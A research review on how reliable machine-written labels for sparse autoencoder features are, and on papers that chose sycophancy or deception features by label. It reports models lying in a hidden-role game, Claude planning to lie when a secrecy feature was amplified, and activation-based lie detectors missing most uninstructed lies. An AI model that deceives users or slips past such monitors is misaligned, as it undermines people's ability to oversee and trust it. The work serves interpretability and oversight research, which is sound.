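*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the explanations GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 of these neurons had explanations with high scores, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They also tested whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the poor results may be due as much to the neurons as to the labels.

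In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted SAE features by category, using a dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the dictionary and assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand. For each feature, they could see 20 activating examples and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest.

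| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy: the examples have no common pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels miss a pattern in topic, domain or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Labels miss a surface pattern, such as a prefix | under 1% | 7% | 5% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

On these figures, the SAE is the main source of bad labels. If a feature's examples have nothing in common, no explainer can label it well, and a more capable one may only write a more convincing bad label. The experts rarely attributed a bad label to the explainer missing a pattern in topic or tone, but this error seems especially likely with features for deception or sycophancy, because those behaviours depend on context.

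The percentages are rough because the classifier produced nearly all of them. To check it, one author labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Measured against that set, the experts' manual judgments had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the categories, while the classifier's had an F1 of only 0.23 to 0.29. Automatic scores could not replace the experts either, since a rule that used only those scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

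The study also suggests that seeing a label first can distort a person's judgment. One expert, who read the labels before the examples, in three cases rejected a feature's labels and later accepted them. In one of these cases, the labels described something missing, and the expert later found that idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who looked at the examples first made no such reversals. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first piece of information one gets. Three cases from one person are weak evidence, but the concern applies directly to label search, where the researcher has typed "deception" and read a matching label before seeing any examples.

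In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) filtered Neuronpedia's labels before using them to train a model that writes labels from a feature's direction alone. The labels varied a lot in reliability, so they had a language model score whether each feature's examples shared a pattern, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it. They kept only the labels that met a set standard.

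Some tests don't need a human or machine judge. *SAGE* (2025) measures generative accuracy, which is how often a feature activates on new texts that a language model writes to fit its label. He and colleagues applied this test to two layers in each of three models. Texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini generated, activated the feature between 16% and 38% of the time. The range was 19% to 54% with labels by GPT-5 and 19% to 56% with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger explainer usually helps, but in most of these settings more than half of the texts still failed. The test is strict about broad labels, since if a feature labeled "programming instructions" responds only to Dart, a text about another programming language can fit the label and still fail.

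### Labels that are simply wrong

Some labels describe something other than what activates the feature. He et al. found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", which fits "hates" but also thousands of verbs that don't activate the feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a feature that responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label was about technical terms, so a researcher looking for features that handle negation or contrast would have had no reason to open it.

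*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B with the label "references to coffee". The feature responds to the fragment "coff", so it is active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Given the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the unaltered model continued with "coffin". With the feature strongly suppressed, it wrote "casket". Coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, so the examples given to the explainer were probably nearly all about coffee.

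Ronge and colleagues also found labels that were too narrow. A feature labeled as being about Morocco also responds to other words containing "mor". Another, labeled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responds just as strongly to exposure in photography, and suppressing it affected what the model wrote about photography too. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't estimate an error rate from them.

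They also found a coffee feature in layer 18 that matches its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responds to texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and is more active the more closely a sentence concerns coffee. When they raised its activation, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. A researcher could not tell from the two labels that this feature tracks a drink while the other tracks a string of four letters.

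### Many features with the same label

A label can be accurate and still not identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often features share a label. The data are 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a very small research model, which researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project called Sparse Feature Circuits. (McCann gives 470 labels for Gemma and 277 for Pythia with one duplicate, which would make 746 rather than 722.)

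These 722 features have only 235 distinct labels. The most common are "plural nouns" (101 features in 18 layers), "plural animate nouns" (36 features) and "promotes singular verbs" (25 features). 593 features (82%) share their label with at least one other, and 291 (40%) share it with at least nine others. The average label covers 3.07 features, but a feature picked at random shares its label with about 20 others, judging by the group sizes that McCann lists, because a few large groups contain many of the features.

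McCann also expresses the loss in bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. The label provides 6.65 of these on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2 equally likely features.

The features labelled "plural nouns" vary. The researchers who labelled them wrote in optional notes that some were active in algebra, some in scientific texts and some in several languages, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were". A search of the short labels would miss these notes.

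Detection scores don't reveal shared labels. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test passages, they necessarily get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests a label against similar features:

1. For a feature f, find the k features whose activations overlap most with those of f.
2. For each such neighbour g, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, f fires on t⁺ and g doesn't, while g fires on t⁻ and f doesn't.
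3. Show a scorer the label of f with each text, and ask how likely f is to fire.
4. Count how often t⁺ gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose f responds to financial fraud, g responds to characters who lie in novels, and both are labelled "deception". The label fits t⁺ and t⁻ equally well, so the score is about 0.5. Relabelling f as "reports of financial fraud" would bring the score close to 1. McCann estimates that computing the score with eight neighbours and four pairs for each takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann hasn't yet tested the method on real labels.

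The paper also suggests a less compute-intensive alternative, dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101 ≈ 0.009. That seems too harsh, because a model may well have many features that respond to plural nouns, and labeling each of them accurately isn't a mistake.

People wrote all of these labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, since explainers see fewer examples and tend to write generic phrases, but this is an inference and may be wrong for two reasons. The 15 most common labels in the data all concern nouns, verbs, "he" or "she", so the collection concentrates on one area of grammar, where overlap is likely. Machine-written labels are also often longer than these, which average three words, and longer labels are less likely to match exactly.

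He and colleagues measured how often machine-written labels had similar meanings when their features had dissimilar directions. Among 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.7% for labels by Claude. One such pair of default labels was "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Machine labels therefore have this problem too, though its size depends a lot on the explainer. These rates aren't comparable with McCann's 82% because He and colleagues counted similar labels, not identical ones.

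Features with identical labels tie in a label search. If 40 features are labeled "deception", all 40 are equally similar to any query, and a researcher who keeps the top five gets an arbitrary five. The other 35 may behave differently when the model lies. A paper that reports on "the deception feature" can't be checked unless it gives the feature's layer and number.

### Labels describe inputs, not effects

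Most explainers see only the texts that activate a feature, so the label describes the feature's inputs, and its effect on what the model writes next may be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests how well labels describe both. Its output-centred methods base labels on a feature's effects instead of its activating examples, and these labels are often more abstract. Combining both types of evidence gave the best results on both tests, and in some cases the combined label had a meaning that neither part had alone.

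He and colleagues used the same two tests. Averaged over their six settings, replacing the default labels with labels by GPT-5 raised the input score by 13 points but the output score by only 3. This makes sense if the explainer still works from activating examples, because a more capable explainer can describe those examples better, but they contain little information about the model's next words.

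Suppose a feature activates at the end of a user's question and makes the model more likely to give a false answer. Its examples would be full of question marks, so its label would probably be "questions". Another feature might activate on betrayals in crime novels without affecting whether the model tells the truth, and an explainer could reasonably label it "deception". Neuronpedia's newer prompt includes the tokens whose probability the feature raises, which should help when the effect is a particular word, but there is no single token for a false answer.

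### High scores without a trained model

Label scores can also be high when the language model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines SAEs trained on language models with random weights. Under some conditions, the labels for their features scored similarly to those for trained models. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can learn features for those words and an explainer can label them correctly. Features from trained models were more abstract, especially in later layers, but average label scores often failed to reflect the difference. The paper doesn't conclude that SAEs on trained models are worthless.

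*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model but fixes either the SAE's encoder or its feature directions at random values, and trains only the rest of the SAE. These baselines came within 3% to 8% of fully trained SAEs at classifying texts from the activations of five features. A version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points reconstructed the model's activations about as well as a trained SAE. McCann cites the paper as showing that random baselines also match trained SAEs on label scores.

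A high score for the label "deception" is evidence that the feature fires on a recognisable kind of text, perhaps text containing words like "lied" and "fraud", but not that the model has learned a concept of deception, let alone that it uses one when it answers.

### What these errors do to a search for deception

The invented cases in this table show how each fault would affect a search for "deception".

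| Fault | Example | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Label broader than the feature, and contains the query word | A feature for card tricks has the label "deception" | False positive |
| Label more general than the query | A feature for concealing a motive has the label "social interaction" | Hidden feature |
| Label names a word, but the feature responds to a fragment | A feature for "dece" has the label "deceit" and also fires on "December" | False positive |
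| No real pattern | A few of a noisy feature's examples happen to mention lies | False positive |
| Label misses the context | A feature for claims that the speaker knows to be false has the label "factual statements" | Hidden feature |
| Label describes inputs only | A feature that promotes false answers has the label "questions" | Hidden feature |
| Many features share a label | Forty features have the label "deception" | An arbitrary few reach the top of the list |

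Most of the false positives in the table have words about deception in their examples, while most of the hidden features don't. This is a particular problem for deception because a successful lie looks like an honest statement. If an explainer is given 20 fluent, confident, false claims and doesn't detect that they are false, its label probably won't mention lying. Coffee features are easier to label, since texts about coffee usually contain the word. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that labels can also be deliberately misleading.

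Noisy features could account for a large share of the false matches. If 45% of a dictionary of 16,384 features are noisy, about 7,400 labels describe patterns that don't exist. If one in 200 of those labels mentions lying or fraud, a search for deception returns 37 noisy features, compared with the 8 true deception features in the last section's example. Keeping only labels with high scores would still let through about 21 of the 37, at the error rate of the score-only rule in the DECODE study. It might also drop true deception features whose labels are vague.

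## Published findings that rest on features chosen by label

Three recent papers chose features for sycophancy or deception largely by their labels, then drew conclusions about what happens inside a model. Each paper prints at least some of the labels, so readers can check how well they match the concept. The papers differ in how close that match is, and even more in what the researchers did to test the features afterwards.

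### A search for "sycophantic"

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked whether models become less sycophantic when they reason step by step before answering. They gave six models about 6,000 questions, some with a correct answer and others, such as moral dilemmas, without one. They then added a suggested answer to the prompts, presented as the opinion of either the user or a Stanford professor. They counted a model as sycophantic if it switched from its original answer to the suggested one.

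Reasoning usually made models less likely to switch from a correct answer to the professor's wrong suggestion. Qwen2.5 7B switched 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 16% to 25%. These figures come from the models' answers, so they don't depend on any feature.

To look inside three open models, Feng and colleagues mainly used the tuned lens, a method that translates a layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. They interrupted each chain of reasoning at regular points, prompted for an answer, and calculated

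ΔL = logit(original answer) − logit(sycophantic answer)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. A positive ΔL means the model leans towards its original answer at that point. This method doesn't use feature labels either.

Feng and colleagues mention labels only in an appendix. They searched Neuronpedia's labels for "sycophantic" and say they kept the top 50 features for each model, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. However, their tables list only 33 features for Llama, 32 for Qwen (including three duplicates) and 20 for Gemma, for a total of 82 different features instead of 150. The appendix doesn't explain the gap. The researchers may have dropped some results, or the tables may be incomplete, so a reader can't tell exactly which features went into the analysis.

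The 82 labels fall roughly into these groups.

| What the label is about | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, pleasing people or going along with them | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Another attitude or behaviour towards people | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Nothing clearly related | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 29 | 20 |

This sorting is a matter of judgment, and the middle row is broad enough to include "respect", "fans", "leadership" and "power struggles". Even so, only 6 of the 82 labels are close to sycophancy, and 26 have no clear connection to it. None of the labels contains the word "sycophantic" or a variant of it.

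Qwen has the best matches: "people pleasing", "insincerity or flattery", "imitation is flattery", "compliance" and "say 'ok'". The closest Llama label is "receiving compliments". The Llama list also includes "presidential", "tragic", "cultural" (twice), "Democratic" (twice) and the word fragment "icial". One of the Gemma labels is about events involving pursuit or chasing.

A top-50 search returns 50 features even if none of them fits, and it seems to have returned poor matches here. Some may match the form of the query more than its meaning. "Respective" appears in both the Llama and the Qwen results, and many of the unrelated Llama labels are single adjectives, like the query. The Llama and Qwen labels are mostly one to three words long, while Gemma's are whole phrases, probably because a different explainer or prompt produced them. The feature numbers also suggest that the Llama dictionary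 is about eight times as large as Gemma's, which made it more likely to include a close label, but its best match was still about compliments.

Llama may still have a sycophancy feature. It might be one of the "friendly" features, since labels are often too broad or wrong. But Feng and colleagues would have needed to test this, because the label can't be the evidence for it.

### What the rising and falling curves can mean

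For each model, Feng and colleagues took 50 chains of reasoning that corrected a sycophantic answer and 50 that ended in one. They divided each chain into 100 equal parts, added up each feature's activation over the tokens in each part, and averaged these sums over the chains to get a curve for each feature. They rescaled each curve separately and also plotted the sum of all the curves.

In the corrected chains, the features' activation peaked early, fell sharply within the first half and stayed low. In the sycophantic chains, it fell less or rose. Feng and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning gradually weakens the model's internal representation of sycophancy.

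The rescaling makes the total hard to interpret. If it divides each curve by its own maximum, a feature that falls from 50 to 25 has the same curve as one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and both count equally in the total. "Receiving compliments" would then have one thirty-third of the weight in the Llama total, and the 12 unrelated features together would have more than a third. If the compliments feature rose from 0.5 to 1 while the other 32 fell from 1 to 0.5, the total would fall from 32.5 to 17.

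The two groups of chains may also cover different subjects. The models were much more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer, such as whether to let a religious spouse take the children to church. The sycophantic chains therefore probably include more of these questions, and the corrected chains more mathematics and factual questions. Feng and colleagues don't describe matching the groups by type of question. A model reasoning about a family dispute is likely to mention respect and relationships throughout, while a model solving an algebra problem might mention the user's suggestion at the start and then write equations. A feature for respect would stay active in the family dispute and fade in the algebra, even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy.

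Each part is also only one or two tokens long, because Gemma's chains average about 149 tokens. The first few parts would be mostly stock openings such as "Let's consider", which could activate features for friendliness. This might explain an early peak, but not why the two groups differ, because both have similar openings.

A comparison with other features would settle much of this. If 50 features found by searching for "weather" also became less active in the corrected chains and stayed active in the sycophantic ones, the pattern would reflect the text and not sycophancy. The same would be true if 50 random, similarly active features showed the pattern. The appendix describes no comparison features. Plotting the curves separately for mathematics and moral dilemmas would also help.

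Feng and colleagues point out that the curves agree with their tuned lens results, but this is weaker support than it sounds because they sorted the chains by their final answers. The tuned lens was therefore bound to show a difference between the groups by the end, and any set of features that fell in one group but not the other would agree with it. They had also picked the layers where the tuned lens showed the earliest and clearest shifts and an SAE was available.

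The appendix therefore supports only the claim that features with mostly social labels faded sooner in the corrected chains. The Qwen features for flattery and people-pleasing are worth testing further. The paper's main conclusion, that a model can become more or less sycophantic as it reasons, is based on the tuned lens and does not depend on the appendix.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

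*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) studied when language models claim to be conscious, and used features whose labels fit its topic much better. Its main prompt tells a model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into itself. After this prompt, seven commercial models reported some kind of experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of them almost never did so after control prompts, such as an instruction to write about the Roman Empire.

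Berg and colleagues steered features in Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's service to test whether the models were playing a role. The features' labels include "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The researchers write only that they "identified" a set of such features, and they give no search query, number of candidates or selection rule. They probably searched by label, since Goodfire's service offers label search and the paper describes the features only by their labels.

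In each trial, Berg and colleagues picked two to four features at random from the set, suppressed or amplified all of them, and asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of the 50 trials with suppressed features and 16% of the 50 with amplified ones. If its claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made those claims more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be playing a role when it denies being conscious.

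They ran three checks on this result.

They repeated the steering after the control prompts, with 20 trials for each prompt and direction. The model never claimed to have experiences, so suppressing the features doesn't make it answer yes to everything.

They also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression gave the better score in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

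Finally, they asked the model for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. It should have produced more of this content if suppressing the features simply weakened its training to avoid certain outputs, but it didn't. Most scores stayed near the minimum. The largest change came from amplifying the features, which raised average toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale. This is reasonable evidence against a general weakening of that training, although training to avoid violent content may be harder to undo than training to deny being conscious.

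These checks go well beyond Feng and colleagues' appendix, but Berg and colleagues report no test with unrelated features. Steering several features strongly could change a model's answers whatever the features are about. If suppressing features for cooking or business letters also led to claims of consciousness in 96% of trials, the result would have nothing to do with deception. Choosing random combinations doesn't address this, because every combination comes from the same set of features. The TruthfulQA result also lacks this test, and amplifying unrelated features might make the model less accurate too. That result compares suppression with amplification, so it doesn't show that suppression makes the model more truthful than it normally is.

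Even if only these features have the effect, the conclusion about role-play requires that they track the model's own deception. A label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, and amplifying a feature that activates on texts about deception may just make the model write about deception. Some of the amplified answers fit this explanation. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it wrote, "My words are a fabrication of awareness." A model steered towards the topic of fakery might well call its own awareness fake, and so deny being conscious, because of the topic rather than because it was lying.

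Both explanations predict the same yes-or-no answers. A better test would record whether the features are active when the unsteered model denies being conscious, and when it lies about something that the researchers can verify. (In another experiment, features with deception labels stayed silent while models lied.)

Berg and colleagues don't claim that current models are conscious. They accept that suppressing the features might partly undo the model's training to deny consciousness, and that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play.

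### Features for keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) chose features using labels and two other criteria. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using ready-made transcoders. In each of their 100 prompts, the model is told to hide a random string such as "xhf2l1jk", and the user then asks for it. They define deception as withholding information because of explicit instructions, so they count the model as deceptive whenever it doesn't reveal the string, even if it says "I can't share that" and tells no lie. The results are therefore about keeping a secret on instruction, which may involve different features from lying.

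They selected features in four steps:

1. They computed an attribution graph for a prompt, which maps how features influence each other and the model's output.
2. They chose starting words in the prompt, such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential".
3. They followed the connections from these words to the output and noted features whose labels concerned negation, concealment or secrecy.
4. They steered the noted features and kept those that made the model switch between hiding the string and revealing it.

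This method is stricter than a plain label search because the graph limits the candidates to features that were active and connected to the output, and the last step tests what the selected features do. But researchers still use labels to choose which of the connected features to test.

The final list has 112 entries but only 108 different features. One feature in layer 8 appears three times under slightly different names. Twenty-nine entries are labeled "secret", and nine have labels about revealing things, such as "disclosure" and "unveiling". Only two labels, "concealment and deception" and "deception and perception", mention deception.

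The ten features that occurred in the most prompts include "negation", "data privacy" and "masking or delays". "Negation and inability" occurred in 91 of the 100 prompts, perhaps because it helps the model write "I can't". If so, it may be a feature for refusing, and it should also occur in honest refusals.

The last selection step can also let irrelevant features through. Lim and colleagues repeated it on multiple prompts and stored a feature when steering it flipped an output. If steering an irrelevant feature flipped the output in 5% of prompts, it would have a 64% chance of flipping at least one output in 20 prompts. They don't report how many candidates failed, which makes it harder to judge how demanding the test was.

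The steering itself was strong. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times a feature's activation x, which gives

x + 5x = 6x  or  x − 5x = −4x

Negative steering therefore doesn't just switch a feature off. It pushes the feature to a negative value, which it would normally never have.

Steering the ten most frequent features negatively made the model reveal the string in every prompt where it had hidden it. Steering them positively made the model hide the string in 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in 50% of the prompts where it had hidden it. These disclosures are hard to explain if the features control deception, because amplifying the features should make the model keep the secret. Perhaps a large push in either direction disrupts the model's ability to follow the instruction. Lim and colleagues count the disclosures as false positives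 and conclude that negative steering is more reliable.

Unlike the other two papers, this one has comparison features. Lim and colleagues steered 100 groups of ten features and found that the ten most frequent features had a significantly larger effect than those groups. But they drew the groups from the rest of their own list of secrecy features, so the test can't show that secrecy features matter more than other kinds of features.

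The ten features were also active more often than the others, so they would have had a larger effect even if all the features were equally powerful when active. The steering multiplies a feature's activation, so it doesn't change a feature whose activation is zero. On average, 7.1 of the ten were active in each prompt. No other feature on the list was active in more than 55 of the 100 prompts, so a comparison group had at most 5.5 active features per prompt on average, and probably far fewer.

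Lim and colleagues then tested a pair of features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", which had the most connections to the other features in the set of ten. Steering this pair negatively made the model reveal the string in every prompt where it had hidden it. The 28 pairs of the other eight features did so in 45.8% of cases on average. With positive steering, the rates were 17.3% for the chosen pair and 3.7% for the others.

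The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons. If a p-value here is the share of comparison groups that do at least as well as the chosen features, 28 pairs can't give a value below about 0.03, and 100 groups can't give one below about 0.01. The difference between 100% and 45.8% is still large, but the 45.8% also shows that steering almost any two of these frequent features often changes the answer. Two equally frequent features for punctuation or polite phrasing might do the same, and Lim and colleagues didn't test any.

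The researchers acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that their manual selection of features may be biased. They also tested only one model and one steering strength.

### Sorting labels with a language model

Researchers can also have a language model read the labels and keep those that fit a concept. For Feng and colleagues' lists, this would probably have removed "icial", "presidential" and "Democratic". The model can also reject every label, whereas a top-50 search always returns 50. With a strict definition of sycophancy, it might well have rejected all 20 Gemma labels, and the researchers would have known that their search had found no good match.

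When a language model filters the labels, the ones it keeps depend on its instruction. A model asked for labels "related to sycophancy" may accept "respect" and "fans", but it should reject both if asked for labels about flattering people or agreeing in order to please them. A paper that uses such a filter should print the instruction and the rejected labels.

Filtering can't correct wrong labels. In the earlier example, a search returns 57 features, of which 8 track deception. Suppose that 30 of the 49 false matches have labels that a careful reader would reject, such as "card tricks", and that the other 19 have labels that wrongly name deception. The reader would keep 8 true features and 19 false ones. Precision would rise from 14% to 30%, but recall would stay at 40%, because filtering can't add features that the search missed.

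Applying the filter to every label in the dictionary would avoid the quirks of the search, such as "respective" matching a query about flattery, but it would still miss a deception feature labeled "questions". If the same language model had written the labels, it might also tend to accept its own mistakes.

The filter works better if the language model is given the activating examples along with the labels, as it was when Meng and colleagues filtered Neuronpedia's labels. This would catch many noisy features and some wrong labels. It would not reliably separate a feature for stories about liars from one that is active when the model being studied lies, since the examples for both could contain many lies.

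### How Anthropic found its safety features

In 2024, Anthropic reported features for deception, secrecy, sycophancy and other safety topics in Claude 3 Sonnet. It used SAEs trained on a middle layer of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. To find these features, the researchers mainly ran the model on text about a concept and looked at which features were most active. They often used several prompts at once and excluded features that were also active on unrelated prompts. They then read the machine-written labels to understand the results, and compared a label to a helpful "variable name".

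Their main example of deception shows the advantage of this order. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they set this feature to twice its maximum recorded activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. The researchers note that they might not have predicted this feature's role in advance. A search for "deception" or "lying" would probably have missed it.

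However, amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also made Claude answer truthfully, and searching labels for "honesty" could well have found that feature.

Amplifying a feature for secrecy and discretion to five times its maximum made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. Amplifying one for sycophantic praise made it congratulate a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude had pointed out that the saying was old. For refusal, the researchers looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. They found a general feature for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, violence and credit card theft, which a search for "refusal" might well have missed.

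These are individual demonstrations, often with activations far above the normal range, rather than measurements over many prompts. For comparison, the researchers also calculated directions for a few concepts by subtracting the model's activations on unrelated prompts from its activations on relevant ones. Steering along these directions usually didn't have the intended effect, even where steering the feature did, so being related to the topic wasn't enough for a direction to work. But they calculated the directions from very few examples, and a larger set might have worked better.

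Some names also suggest more than the examples support. A "treacherous turn" is a term from AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The published examples for the "treacherous turns" feature include companies that change their behaviour after a takeover and websites that add adverts once they dominate a market. The feature seems to respond to betrayal after gaining trust or power, including by an AI. A reader who sees only the name could easily think it responds specifically to the AI scenario.

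Anthropic's researchers warned against reading too much into their findings and distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They argued that a model trained on many stories about betrayal will naturally have features for it, so the existence of such features is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. They wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They considered it more important to learn when the features are active, for example during attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

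They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to all the text that fits its description. Their demonstrations therefore support claims about what particular features do when amplified, but not the claim that these are the only or main features for deception or sycophancy.

### Whether label search only proposes hypotheses

Researchers who use label search can reply that it only suggests candidates, which the experiment then tests. This is a good defence if the experiment could have shown that a candidate was wrong. Similarly, a chemist's hunch about a compound doesn't matter once the compound has passed a proper trial.

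Feng and colleagues' appendix doesn't meet this condition. They describe no test that could have ruled out a feature between the search and the curves. The curves would look exactly the same even if the "friendly" and "presidential" features had nothing to do with sycophancy. The only reason to call the features "sycophancy-related" is their labels, so the labels serve as evidence and not just as a source of ideas.

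Berg and colleagues tested their features on TruthfulQA, where no effect or the opposite effect would have counted against the link with honesty. But they tested the features mainly as a set and don't describe rejecting any. They also rely on what the labels mean when they infer, from the features' effect on the model's claims, that the model may be role-playing its denials.

Lim and colleagues came closest to using labels as the defence describes, because they kept a noted feature only if steering it changed the outcome. This test shows that a feature can affect whether the model reveals a string, but not that it has the same role when a model lies about its reasons or invents a fact, so passing the test doesn't make "data privacy" a deception feature.

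The defence also applies only to the features that were tested. Lim and colleagues conclude that deceptive behaviour depends on a small subset of recurring features, but they followed only connections to features with labels about negation, concealment or secrecy. A feature for obeying instructions could have mattered more than any of the ten on their list and still been left out.

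## Deception features that stayed silent while models lied

Berg and colleagues found that steering features with deception labels changed what Llama 3.3 70B claimed about itself. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) chose deception features by label and had models lie in a game. But most of the features they checked stayed inactive, and steering didn't stop the lies. The four researchers worked without a compute budget and call their results preliminary.

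### A game that rewards lying

The game is based on Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the group elects the Leader president within ten rounds.

The model receives a prewritten transcript of the early rounds instead of playing them. In the transcript, it is the Leader and a candidate for president in round six. Two other players demand to know its party, and one says that silence will count as a confession. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon offenders. The model's next speech is easy to score because it is either a lie or an admission.

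DeLeeuw and colleagues tested 38 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, and every one lied at least once. All six models tested on a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties also lied at least once. But the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and even a model that lies in 20% of games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted its role in one variant. The researchers also lost some records when a hosting service closed.

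The prompt starts by ordering the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the lying was spontaneous. The lies in the game fall between instructed and uninstructed ones, because the prompt supplies the goal but doesn't tell the model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that lie detectors that read a model's activations separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of an 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of a 70B model's. Features that were inactive during the game might likewise be active during other kinds of lies, and vice versa.

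### Five features in Gemma

The team looked inside a model by searching Gemma Scope's feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They name five features in the main text.

| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most examples |
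| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The active feature could reflect the model hiding its role, or it could reflect the game's subject matter, since the transcript is full of secret roles and hidden agendas.

The appendix describes some of these features differently. It labels 5665 as secrecy in relationships, and lists 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged". This fits the main text if "flagged" means that the keyword searches kept returning these features, but contradicts it for two of the three if it means that they were active. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation values or counts of examples that would show which meaning is correct.

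They also leave out the layer, and the one model size they mention, "Gemma 2 8B", doesn't exist. Without the model and layer, a feature number doesn't identify a feature. Neuronpedia has a likely match for feature 6442 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini labelled it as words related to deception or manipulation strategies, but two Gemini models labelled it as firing after forms of the verb "to be". If the Gemini labels are right, the team was tracking a grammatical feature. However, such a feature would probably have fired somewhere in a speech, so those labels may be incomplete, or this may not be the feature the team used.

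A more basic uncertainty is whether the team measured the features they had selected. The appendix describes taking feature numbers from one Gemma Scope set and then using "the IT version of the SAE", meaning one for the instruction-tuned model. Each SAE numbers its features independently, so if the team reused the original numbers in a different SAE, they measured five arbitrary features. They may well have repeated the search in the right SAE instead.

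### A text about deception and a model that deceives

A feature that responds to the vocabulary of deceit should be active on "She tricked him into signing the contract", which describes deception. It should stay silent when the Fascist Leader lies by saying "I am a Liberal", because an honest Liberal would say exactly the same words.

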